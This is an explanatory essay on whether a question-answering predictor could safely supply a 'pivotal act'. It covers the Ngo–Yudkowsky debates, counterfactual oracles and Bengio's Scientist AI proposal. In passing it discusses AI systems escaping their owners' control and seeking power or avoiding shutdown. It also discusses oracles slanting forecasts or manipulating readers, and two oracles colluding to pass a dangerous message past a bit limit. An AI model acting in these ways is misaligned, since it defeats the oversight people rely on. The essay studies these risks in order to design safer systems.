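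Agents also did the work. They searched the web, wrote and ran code, and decided what to try next. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes a similar earlier study in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace, access to a shared forum and a server to score their ideas. A passive predictor could replace part of this work. Trying 150 methods at half an hour each takes about 75 hours of training, and an accurate predictor could rank the methods beforehand so that people only had to run the best few. People would still have to invent the methods and write the code. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up measurable safety work, but not that a system confined to answering questions could have done it.

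The results didn't restrain any rival either. Another company could use the methods to make its models less deceptive, which would be useful, but it could also ignore them and build whatever it liked.

### Does a pivotal weak act exist?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there are no pivotal weak acts. He starts from the view that people can't stop their rivals unaided, since otherwise they wouldn't need to wait for an AI. Stopping rivals therefore takes something people couldn't have worked out alone, and he argues that a system able to work it out is too powerful for weakness to make it safe. He gives the example of setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to argue scientifically about everything, which he writes would be "cool" but wouldn't stop Facebook's laboratory.

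His second argument is about training. Developers can safely teach a system a task if it can fail millions of times without doing much harm. They couldn't make even a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. The system would therefore have to succeed at a task very unlike the ones it was trained on.

AI companies protect their data centres in similar ways, so an AI able to shut down a rival's project could probably also break out of its owner's control, which further supports his argument. This point is weaker against a predictor, which doesn't break into anything itself, although its owner might use it to learn how.

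But it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, and Yudkowsky's evidence is partly that people have looked for pivotal weak acts without finding any. People are still looking. *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, includes a 2024 question about bacteria that decompose metal and a 2025 post offering a "better version" of the pivotal act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, paraphrases Yudkowsky more cautiously, as claiming that the only *known* pivotal acts require a powerful AGI. This claim is easier to defend and allows that someone may yet find a weak one, but it is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on an oracle.

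The argument from what people can already do is also incomplete because it treats ability as all or nothing, when a great deal depends on how much time and money a task takes. Mathematicians might eventually have proved many of OpenAI's results, but not with only three hours of computing for each. OpenAI's model may not count as weak, though. An act to stop rival developers might need a hundred million hours of careful but ordinary work, such as checking the records of every large data centre for signs of forbidden training. That would be too expensive for people to do today, but an AI could do it without any superhuman insight. Inspectors would still need permission to see the records, however quickly an AI could read them.

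azsantosk's forum post *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022) has a similar difficulty. It takes up Yudkowsky's remark that he would be extremely interested in a pivotal act made only of proofs. The owners would first use a mathematical AI to earn $100 billion or more, in finance or materials science, for example. They would spend the money on an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research, and the AI would help it to break codes and find flaws in software. The agency would then build support for a worldwide ban, perhaps with a rule that only closely monitored cloud companies may own the most advanced chips. The post puts the yearly budgets of the American agencies NSA and CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years.

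azsantosk admits to having spent much less time on the last step, which is the one that would stop rivals. A commenter pointed out that the post contains two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. azsantosk agreed, and granted that a very rich backer could start on the second plan without waiting for the AI. This concession fits Yudkowsky's reasoning rather well. It is also a reason to examine the second plan more closely, because if a ban would work, there is no need to wait for a mathematical AI before pursuing one.

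Other proposals stay closer to pure mathematics. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) suggests giving mathematically specified problems to a boxed AI and using interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a strong prover and is very likely to catch a false claim. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* collects possible uses, but its author expects only two or three to be practical with systems built before AI progress becomes explosive. Commenters there objected that, as with Alice's oracle, somebody must first state the task formally.

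*Provably safe systems* (2023) probably contains the proposal closest to a pivotal weak act. Data-centre chips would run an AI program only if it had a certificate of safety, and factories wouldn't sell chips that lacked this check. An AI would search for the proofs of safety, and even a very powerful one couldn't prove a false theorem. This would stop rivals without destroying anything. But the proofs require a mathematical definition of "safe", which nobody can yet give for a general AI system, and a definition that missed something important would let dangerous programs through with valid proofs. Chipmakers everywhere would also have to adopt the checks, and developers could keep using the chips they already have.

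A predictor's part in each task ends well before a rival has to stop:

| Task | What the owner asks | What the predictor returns | What others still have to do | Do rivals stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying AI chips | Would this device disable nearly all AI chips? | A probability, or a design in pieces | Build and release the device; keep chip factories closed | Yes, until they replace the chips |
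| Designing nanotechnology | Which structure would do this job? | A design in pieces | Make it, test it and use it for another act | Not until that act succeeds |
| Emulating researchers | Would this scanner copy a brain faithfully? | A probability, or a design in pieces | Build the scanner and the computer; the copies must then solve alignment | No, but the researchers gain thousands of years |
| Solving alignment | Would a model trained this way deceive its users? | An expected failure rate | Invent methods, train models and get others to adopt them | Only if a safe agent stops them; adoption would make their AI safer |
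| Proving theorems | Does this theorem follow from standard set theory? | A probability; the theorem oracle gives a checked yes | Find a theorem whose proof would matter | No |
| Paying for a ban | Which inventions or investments would make money? | Forecasts and proofs | Fund the monitoring and win international agreement | Yes, if governments enforce the ban |
| Certifying programs for chips | Is this program safe by our definition? | A probability; a prover would have to supply the certificate | Define "safe"; get every chipmaker to build in the check | Yes, if they need the new chips |

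## Can a plan be dangerous when the system that wrote it cannot act?

In each of these tasks, people would have to carry out whatever the predictor worked out, which looks like a strong safeguard. Instructions for destroying the world's AI chips can't hurt anyone while they sit in a file, and an owner who dislikes them can delete them.

Yudkowsky thinks that preventing a system from acting is a much weaker safeguard than it looks. In his view, the danger comes from searching for a plan that works, and it makes little difference who carries it out. If he is right, premise 5 of the objection applies to oracles as well as agents, and a system that can supply a pivotal act is dangerous even if it only writes.

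### Why it may not matter who carries out the plan

In the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show. If a superintelligence designed nanomachines, it could email the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself, or a person could read them off a screen and retype them into the same email. The laboratory would make the same molecules either way, so Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person send the email.

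Yudkowsky suggested imagining a machine without a mind, because people tend to look for the danger in an AI's character. The machine is a sort of broken time machine that produces whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. It doesn't want anything, but if killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, it may well produce an output that kills them. He calls selection by results "consequentialism" (philosophers use the word for a theory of ethics). A planner also selects by results, and he compared asking for one that doesn't to asking for water that isn't wet.

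Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the debate, restated the point with a business plan. Most plans for getting rich by founding a startup would fail, and they aren't frightening. Suppose instead that someone hands you a plan that works nearly every time anyone tries it, whatever competitors do. It must cover many things that could go wrong, and it might explain how to psychoanalyse competitors and put pressure on their weak points. Soares found such a plan scary regardless of where it came from. A plan that overcomes many different obstacles has to include ways to correct course, and the same corrections could be used to pursue almost any goal.

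The people carrying out the plan can be obstacles too. If they would quit once they learned what step nine involves, a plan that explains step nine at the start will succeed less often than one that doesn't. Soares compared a good plan to a laser that refocuses in fog and finds its way around mirrors. The plan's users want it to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to stop or redirect it, which he considered a very unnatural requirement. He also didn't think it would help much for people and an AI to revise the plan together while carrying it out, because the combination would still be steering events towards a target.

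A small calculation shows why the difficulty of the goal is so important. Suppose the owner of a predictor wants five rival developers to give up building agents. Of every 1,000 plans she might consider, 999 are ordinary ones, such as lobbying for a law, and each has a 0.1% chance of working. The remaining plan is ruthless, perhaps involving blackmail or sabotage, and has a 90% chance. If she looks only at plans that work, the share of ruthless ones is:

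$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.47$$

So ruthless plans go from one in a thousand of all plans to almost half of the successful ones, even though the predictor has no ill will and makes no mistakes. If she instead just wants one developer to publish its safety tests, and ordinary plans for this work half the time, ruthless plans make up about 0.2% of the successes.

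These numbers are invented, and the 90% is especially favorable to ruthless plans, since sabotage can provoke retaliation and blackmailers get caught. If ruthless plans for stopping the five rivals worked only 1% of the time, they would make up about 1% of the successes. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that a plan that achieves something very hard against determined opponents will often, but not always, contain steps its users would reject if they understood them, provided that those steps work much better than decent ones.

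### Can a system plan well without trying to get its way?

Ngo accepted much of this as a description of plans, but thought it applied less to the systems that write them. He pointed out that the visual cortex recognises objects without pursuing any outcome, and suggested that a planning system might produce plans in a similar way. Yudkowsky answered that no animal consists entirely of visual cortex.

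Ngo then proposed a planner that takes a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, and returns a plan for getting from that situation to the goal. The plan would work if the situation were real, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world. An agent, by contrast, would choose what to tell its users to achieve its own goals.

Yudkowsky granted that this was a coherent idea and that such a planner might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he worried that the difference would be easy to undo. If somebody describes the real world to the planner and calls it hypothetical, the planner will return a plan for the real world, and one more line of code could carry it out. He also doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce a system whose goals concern only hypothetical problems, which is part of a separate dispute about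 hidden goals. An answer that would kill or corrupt its readers in an imagined world might also do so to its readers in the real one.

This is a bigger concession than it may seem. The extra line of code is a good reason to guard the planner closely, but a plan on a screen is still less dangerous than one already under way, because people can refuse it, though they may not be able to judge it well.

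Ngo hoped training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. He also doubted that an AI would divide its work this way. For the time machine, making paperclips and deceiving the people nearby are both just outputs that lead to more paperclips.

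Ngo also suggested letting the system give only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program of that kind, and offered one line of code that prints an instruction telling Ngo to go and save the world. He thought the danger depended on how hard the system had to work to find the plan. If people could save the world by following a simple outline that took little work to find, they could write it themselves. But a good outline can be hard to find even if it is easy to follow. Short plans also leave less room for harmful details, and the people who fill in the rest have scruples of their own. They may fill it in badly, however, and a plan to stop several powerful developers probably depends on its details.

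The underlying disagreement is about whether such hard problems can be solved without general, goal-directed reasoning. Yudkowsky used the example of a system trained only to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue ones because the skills are so similar. He thought designing nanomachines and outwitting people might be related in the same way, though less obviously. Someone who knew enough could in principle build a system with one skill and not the other, but he didn't expect that to be the first kind anyone built.

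In a second debate, published in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what it would take to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky said it would require, among other things, throwing away generalisations that had governed earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He asked why a system that could do all this wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can't invent new concepts of this kind. Ngo found the argument fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to make narrow systems do more.

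Ngo also described two models of scientific discovery. In one, scientists deliberately pursue a goal and choose which hypotheses to test, and how. In the other, discovery depends more on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with where the insights will lead. If the second model is right, an oracle might supply the insights without pursuing any goal.

Yudkowsky said the first model was true and the second false. He argued that people have insights because they were looking in the right places, and that they learn where to look from past successes and failures. Ngo agreed that the first was probably closer to the truth for human scientists, but he wasn't sure how much of that was because evolution had done so little to prepare people for science. In physical activity, for which evolution has prepared people far better, a coach can tell a player what to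 practise, but the player relies almost entirely on trained intuitions. An AI trained heavily on science might be more like the player.

Ngo expected mathematics to be like the board game Go, which machines had mastered without what he and Yudkowsky called deep thought. OpenAI's mathematics results of 2026 fit this prediction, but the proofs don't show whether the thinking behind them was shallow. Yudkowsky had agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science. He could imagine a system doing science with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he would have been surprised to see it.

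The calculation about ruthless plans doesn't change if Ngo is right about shallow systems, because it assumes nothing about how the predictor works. But the chance that the system slants a plan against its own readers would change. At the end of the second debate, Soares named two remaining disagreements. One was whether "deep generality" is a useful concept that marks the point where AI becomes frightening. The other was how easily politics, or AI that isn't frightening, could end the danger from rivals. If ordinary politics has a good chance of ending that danger, the owner is closer to the case where ruthless plans are 0.2% of the successes than to the one where they are nearly half.

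### Forecasting, scoring and finding

The danger of a predictor's answer also depends on what its owner asks for. The mayor from the earlier example could make three quite different requests about her city's roads.

She could ask for a forecast: "How many people will die on our roads next year if we change nothing?" The predictor estimates the number of deaths under one course of action. The estimate may be wrong, but nobody searched through thousands of questions to find one that the predictor gets wrong. A forecast can still affect what it forecasts. For instance, a published prediction that a bank will fail may start a run on it.

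Yudkowsky discussed something close to this, an AI that does science only on observations it had no part in producing. He thought it would be more dangerous than an AI that did pure mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than one that did active science. He also said that no pivotal act used only this passive kind of science.

She could ask for a score: "If we carry out the transport department's plan, how likely are deaths to fall by a fifth?" People wrote this plan, so somebody in the department can probably explain why each step is there, even if the plan is foolish or cruel.

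Or she could ask the predictor to find a plan: "Which plan is most likely to cut deaths by a fifth?" A search can cover far more plans than her staff could write. The top-ranked plan might be to move the city's main trauma hospital across the boundary, so that the next city counts many of the deaths. The prediction that this would lower the first city's count could be correct. Or the top-ranked plan might be to remove every road sign, which the predictor rates highly because all the trials in its data took place in villages.

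The hospital plan works, but by means the mayor would reject. She can add a rule against moving hospitals and run the search again, but the best remaining plan may use some other means she forgot to forbid. In the first debate, Yudkowsky similarly argued that the world is too complicated for a manageable number of rules to work as well as a mind that pursues the goal directly. The road-sign plan is different because the search has found a mistake in the predictor.

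The wording of a question doesn't always show which kind of request it is. If a program writes 100,000 plans and the mayor asks for a score for each, she has run a search. Her staff do the same on a small scale if they revise one plan forty times and keep every change that raises its score. Like the protein's designer, the mayor can also assume that deaths have fallen and ask which first step most probably led to that, then which second step. Each question looks like a forecast, but together the answers form a plan selected for success. The kind of request depends on how many plans are compared and how strongly the scores determine which one is chosen.

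### How mistakes win a search

Suppose the predictor is excellent but badly overrates one plan in 10,000, giving it a top score it doesn't deserve. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of meeting at least one of them among $n$ plans is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

| Number of plans compared | Chance that at least one is badly overrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
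| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The predictor is equally accurate in every row. Someone who tested it on a few hundred plans would probably never see this mistake, but a search over 100,000 plans would turn up about ten.

Even when a search finds overrated plans, the owner may be unlikely to choose one, because good plans get top scores too. Suppose she picks at random among the top scorers. If one plan in 100 works, a search over 100,000 will find about 1,000 good plans and ten overrated ones, so she has about a 1% chance of picking a bad one. If only one plan in a million works, the same search will find on average 0.1 good plans and ten overrated ones, so about 99% of the top-scoring plans will be overrated.

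Cutting traffic deaths is probably more like the first case, since many cities have done it, and stopping every rival developer more like the second, since people have spent years looking for a way to do it. So a predictor could have a very good reputation on everyday problems and still be unreliable when asked for a pivotal act.

Most overrated plans would fail. A city that takes down its road signs can put them back up, but a failed release of self-replicating machines into the open air may be impossible to reverse. A plan that people can try on a small scale and abandon if it goes badly is much safer than one they have to get right the first time.

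The assumption of independence is also too simple. If the predictor is wrong about how governments respond to sabotage, it may overrate every plan that uses sabotage, and a search will rank many of them near the top. That makes a bad choice more likely, but it also gives the owner a clue, because the leading plans will all depend on the same doubtful idea.

Bengio and colleagues raise a related problem, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. They warn that an AI with enough computing power for planning could turn a small ambiguity in its safety instructions into a disaster.

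### What the Scientist AI proposal concedes

Bengio and colleagues (2025) accept that asking even Scientist AI for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of an agent, although nobody has given it a reward to maximise. One reason is that repeatedly sampling plans that the system considers highly probable may resemble maximising a reward, with similar weaknesses. Another is that if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, a search may find loopholes in them. They are particularly concerned about "instrumental goals", such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any other goal. Their argument is fairly close to Yudkowsky's, but they are more confident that they can counter the danger.

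One of their remedies is the counterfactual query, a question answered on the assumption that nobody will read or act on the answer. For example, the owner might tell the system to assume that a computer will delete its answer immediately. A slanted answer would achieve nothing in that scenario, so the system has no reason to give one. This works well for forecasts but helps less with plans, because the steps of a plan, such as a recipe for a lethal virus, can be dangerous even if the system assumed that nobody would read them.

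Another remedy is a guardrail, here a second instance of Scientist AI that estimates the chance that a proposal breaks the safety rules on at least one plausible reading of them. Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter limit when the system is unsure of its estimate. Suppose the owner accepts at most a 1% chance of serious harm, and the system estimates a 0.5% chance, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 4%. A cautious guardrail uses the 4% figure and blocks the plan.

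A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that, in the search over 100,000 plans, it independently catches 99 of every 100 overrated ones. The chance that any get through then falls from near certainty to about 10%. But two instances of the same system have learned from the same data, so they probably share many misunderstandings. Their mistakes should still differ somewhat, because the second instance is asked about harm instead of success.

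The guardrail can also reject a question if its premise is impossible or extremely unlikely. A conditional probability is the chance that an event and the premise both happen, divided by the chance that the premise happens. If the premise is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer would be as correct as any other. If the premise is only extremely unlikely, small numerical errors can still have a large effect on the result, and a capable AI might exploit them.

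Bengio and colleagues want to keep some planning. To help scientists, they would train a generator to propose experiments. The more an experiment is likely to reveal about which theory is true, the more often the generator would propose it. A guardrail would remove dangerous or unethical proposals, and people would carry out or simulate the rest. This is a fairly mild search over plans. An experiment usually has no opponents, and a good one is nearly as useful as the best.

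### What the remedies cost

These remedies do little to limit the system's usefulness for laboratory science. They limit it much more for an owner who wants to stop a rival, because they block the sort of plan she needs.

Almost any set of safety rules has at least one plausible reading on which stopping unwilling developers harms somebody. Destroying chips destroys property, and even an enforced treaty relies on the threat of punishment. A guardrail that follows the strictest plausible reading would reject most of the proposed ways to stop these developers. The owner could loosen the guardrail, but she would then have the least protection when asking for the most dangerous plans.

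The stricter limit for uncertain estimates causes a similar problem. Nobody has ever carried out a pivotal act, so the system would have little evidence to use and its range of estimates would probably be wide. The guardrail would then block the plan even if it were safe.

The rule against unlikely premises is just as restrictive. To use the protein designer's method to get a plan, the owner would say, "Assume that all five rivals stopped within a year. What did we do first?" If the chance of all five stopping is one in a million, the guardrail should block the answer. She could ask about smaller and more likely steps, such as how to get one government to inspect one data centre. But then she has to work out for herself how the steps fit together, which may be the hardest part.

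She could also limit the size of the search. With ten plans, the chance that any is overrated is only 0.1%. But if one plan in a million works, the chance that any of the ten works is about one in 100,000, so the search would be safe but would almost certainly fail to find a plan that works.

This last calculation treats plans as random draws, but experts write better plans than random draws would produce. Suppose ten teams of diplomats and engineers each draft a scheme for inspecting data centres, and the schemes' real chances of success range from 1% to 20%. A good predictor could identify the scheme with the 20% chance and show where the others would fail. This would be a large benefit from searching only ten plans, and the teams could explain every step. But this approach only works if people can already write a plan with a reasonable chance of success, which Yudkowsky denies.

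Bengio and colleagues write that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it against a rogue one, because regulations and treaties can reduce the danger but not remove it. They don't claim that a restricted predictor could deal with every rival. They would use Scientist AI to help people find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely. Its users would still have to find a design that works, possibly among a great many that only seem to. An overrated design would produce an agent that its builders wrongly believed to be safe.

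## Does a very capable predictor have to have goals of its own?

The calculations about ruthless and overrated plans assumed that the predictor has no stake in what its owner does. Some alignment researchers doubt that this can be true of a very capable system. They argue that a system has to make many small choices to forecast well, about what to pay attention to, which calculation to run next and when to stop. Training strengthens the choices that lead to better forecasts. A system that gets very good at this may eventually work out that more computers or a more predictable world would also improve its forecasts, and pursue those too. It would then be dangerous even if its owner only asked it about road deaths.

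If they are right, premise 5 of the objection (any system that can supply a pivotal act is dangerous) applies to oracles as much as to agents. Asking an oracle only harmless questions would then give no protection, and Bengio's programme would not work.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can steer the world even without a hidden goal, for example by publishing a forecast that starts a bank run. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the oracle publishes a forecast of 2%, but a 99% chance if it publishes 99%. Either forecast would be accurate. If the oracle's training penalises the squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, a forecast $p$ that makes itself true has an average penalty of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.0196 for the forecast of 2% and 0.0099 for the forecast of 99%. The oracle therefore gets about half the penalty if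 it publishes the forecast that ruins the bank, because the outcome is then easier to predict.

The counterfactual query is meant to remove this incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke built it into the oracle's reward. Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which a device hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is:

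$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

Here $o$ is the oracle's answer, $F$ is the true value, and $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The score $S$ is highest on average when the oracle reports the value it expects, so its best answer is $E(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. If the bank would have a 2% chance of failing without any forecast, the oracle answers 2%. Even an oracle that wants to escape has no use for a persuasive answer, because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer.

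Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the published ones, because it was predicting what each company would earn if the forecast stayed hidden.

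A network that learned from published forecasts instead would raise its forecast to 7.8, which would raise the profit to 8.88, and so on until both settled at 10.5. Its forecasts would then be perfectly accurate and would have increased the company's profit by 75%, though nothing in this process requires the network to have any goals.

Predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an owner who asks about future risks wants people to act on the forecast and keep it from coming true. The paper also proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the model that the oracle uses to choose them, so the owner never has to discard a real answer.

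The original design has a serious limitation for pivotal acts. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden, because otherwise the automatic system has nothing to score. By the same reasoning, an owner who asks whether a device would disable nearly all AI chips must be willing to release the device without seeing the answer.

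Using several oracles can also remove the protection. If one oracle's answer disappears and the owner puts the same question to another, the first may base its answer on a prediction that she will read the second's. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar problem with their other design, which limits an oracle to a short list of answers that its owners consider safe. An owner who trusts messages of up to five bits might ask two oracles for five bits each to get a ten-bit answer. If she can't check either half on its own, the oracles could together send a dangerous message.

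### Relabelling what people wrote

Both designs assume that the oracle may already have bad goals and try to make those goals useless. Bengio instead wants to avoid creating such goals. A summary of Wiblin's interview with him compares the intended Predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

Today's language models learn by predicting human text. People usually write because they want something, so Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate human writing will also pick up drives such as self-preservation. Rewarding the model for answers that people like also pushes it to please them. In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that no designer specified.

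They would therefore convert all text into two kinds of record before training. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

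*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. Ordinary training on those pages would push a model towards repeating the claim. Training on the relabelled pages would mainly teach it about the people who write them.

Relabelling alone would train the Predictor to predict only what people say. Another network, the Explainer, therefore generates statements that might explain each record. If the record is that somebody claimed $X$, one of the explanations must be that $X$ is true, and the Predictor must assign that explanation a probability.

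Suppose a construction firm tells the mayor that its crossings are safe, and the Predictor starts from a probability of 50%. The firm would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The new probability is:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

Suppose an inspector calls 95% of safe crossings safe, but only 10% of unsafe ones. If that inspector called a crossing safe, the probability that it is safe would rise to 90%. The mayor could later ask what the firm would say about a crossing or whether the crossing is safe, and she should get different answers.

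### Training without a stake in the outcome

The training objective $J$ gives every possible Predictor $Q$ a penalty, which is zero only for the Bayesian posterior $P_n$. The posterior is the set of probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from a given prior $P_0$ and seeing a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records. Bengio and colleagues call it honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, regardless of what effect the answers might have. It can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

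In principle, a very capable predictor doesn't need goals. The posterior makes the best possible use of a given prior and data, and it doesn't favour any outcome. The practical question is whether a neural network can approximate the posterior closely without acquiring goals.

Bengio and colleagues try to keep the Predictor from developing goals of its own by making its training consequence-invariant. Training may penalise the Predictor for giving a probability that differs from the posterior, but it may not reward or penalise what happens when people use the answer. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, in which a system repeats whatever behaviour earned it a reward. It even rules out choosing between saved copies of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts were after release. Developers may still record what happened and include it in the data for a later training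 run.

This rule will probably be easier to enforce within one run than across a whole company. If a developer keeps the designs whose forecasts sold well and abandons the others, it is selecting designs for the consequences of their forecasts, even if every run obeys the rule.

The Predictor still has to understand the effects of its own forecasts, or it would be wrong about the bank. Its users therefore ask what would happen if the system published a particular forecast, $q$, and look for a value that remains correct after publication:

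$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{do}(\text{publish } q))$$

The "do" means somebody sets the forecast to $q$, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. For the bank, 2% and 99% both satisfy the equation. A separate program then chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that does less harm, so the choice no longer depends on which forecast is easier to get right. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

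The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Let $\sigma Q$ be the Predictor that answers each question as $Q$ would answer the swapped version. Training is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$ as to turn $Q$ into $Q'$. Training therefore can't favor one of two outcomes that differ only by such a swap.

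Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one each turn. Publishing a higher probability of a step up makes a step up more likely. A Predictor could push the number towards +5 by forecasting steps up whenever the number was below 5 and steps down whenever it was above. If the number line were flipped, the same behaviour would push the number towards −5. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to behave the same way in both versions, so it can't steer towards +5, but it can steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

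Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they don't analyse. The mirror image is easy to find for a number line, but it is much less clear what the equally likely mirror image of "the AI escapes its owner's control" would be.

They apply the condition to the training process because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided mistakes and fail to meet it. They admit that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

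### How likely is training to go wrong?

Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path between two harmless points. It starts with a random network, which has no coherent goals because it has hardly any coherent behaviour, and moves towards the posterior. The danger is in between. Bengio and colleagues try to limit it with this inequality:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

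The notation uses the idea of a loss band, a group of Predictors with about the same penalty $J$ and therefore about the same distance from the posterior.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $H$ | A harmful event that the designers specify beforehand |
| $A_{\text{safe}}$ | The largest increase in the log-odds of $H$ that the designers will accept from all the Predictor's answers together |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | The dangerous Predictors, which would exceed this limit even behind a guardrail |
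| $\nu_t(\mathcal{A})$ | The probability that the Predictor is dangerous after $t$ steps of training |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ | The largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ | The largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the odds of $H$ are 1:10,000 when the system never answers, an $A_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.69 would allow its answers to double those odds to 1:5,000.

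The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a dangerous Predictor has to both give answers that help bring about $H$ and underestimate the harm those answers would cause.

Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than $R_{\text{shell}}$ and training multiplies it by no more than $C_{\text{bad}}$, so averaging over the bands proves the result. If one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous at the start and training makes dangerous Predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the probability of ending up with one is at most one in a billion. If training can make them a trillion times more common, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, so it could hold even when the bound gives no reassurance.

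The proof also requires that training never reach a Predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. The wider case for safety needs several more assumptions:

- Bringing about $H$ takes many coordinated mistakes or some very large ones, so one ordinary error isn't enough.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band before training.
- Training doesn't make them much more common within a band. Consequence-invariance is the main reason for believing this.
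- Nobody has designed the prior or chosen the data to produce a harmful result.
- The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail, even though many answers that are acceptable individually could add up to something harmful.

The definition of "dangerous" has two further limitations. It measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, so a Predictor can count as safe because the posterior is wrong about the world. It also compares answering with staying silent, assuming that silence is the cautious choice. That assumption makes sense for a request to design a virus, but less sense if five rivals are building dangerous agents and a useful answer might stop them. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

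### A hundred good moves

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the research programme, used the board game Go to explain why dangerous predictors should be rare. He supposed that only one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and that a player has to find such a move about 100 times. The chance of doing this by picking moves at random is:

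$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{100} = 10^{-200}$$

In bits, this is $\log_2(10^{200}) \approx 664$. Each bit is equivalent to guessing one coin toss correctly. Bengio proposed this number as a measure of agency, because a system that reliably reaches a difficult goal against opposition has to get many choices right. He argued that predictors that slant their answers to gain power must also get many choices right, and so make up an exponentially small share of all predictors.

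The 2026 paper replaces Go with a mental-health chatbot that uses the Predictor as its guardrail. Suppose seriously harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, and 1% of Predictors in a loss band would make any given mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that would make all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence.

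But programs do play Go well, because their training rewards winning. The figure of $10^{-200}$ is the chance of finding a winning strategy by accident, not the chance of finding one through training. Each win or loss can provide up to one bit of information, so in principle 664 games could provide 664 bits, and Go programs train on millions of games. Storing the 664 bits is also easy, since they take up 83 bytes, about one line of text.

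Good predictors are also rare among random networks, and developers rely on training to find them. Bengio and colleagues account for this by comparing Predictors within a loss band, where all of them are about equally accurate. They argue that training selects for accuracy, so it does not favor the dangerous Predictors among those that are equally accurate. Their argument therefore depends on there being no training signal towards coordinated deception.

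### Could training favour deception anyway?

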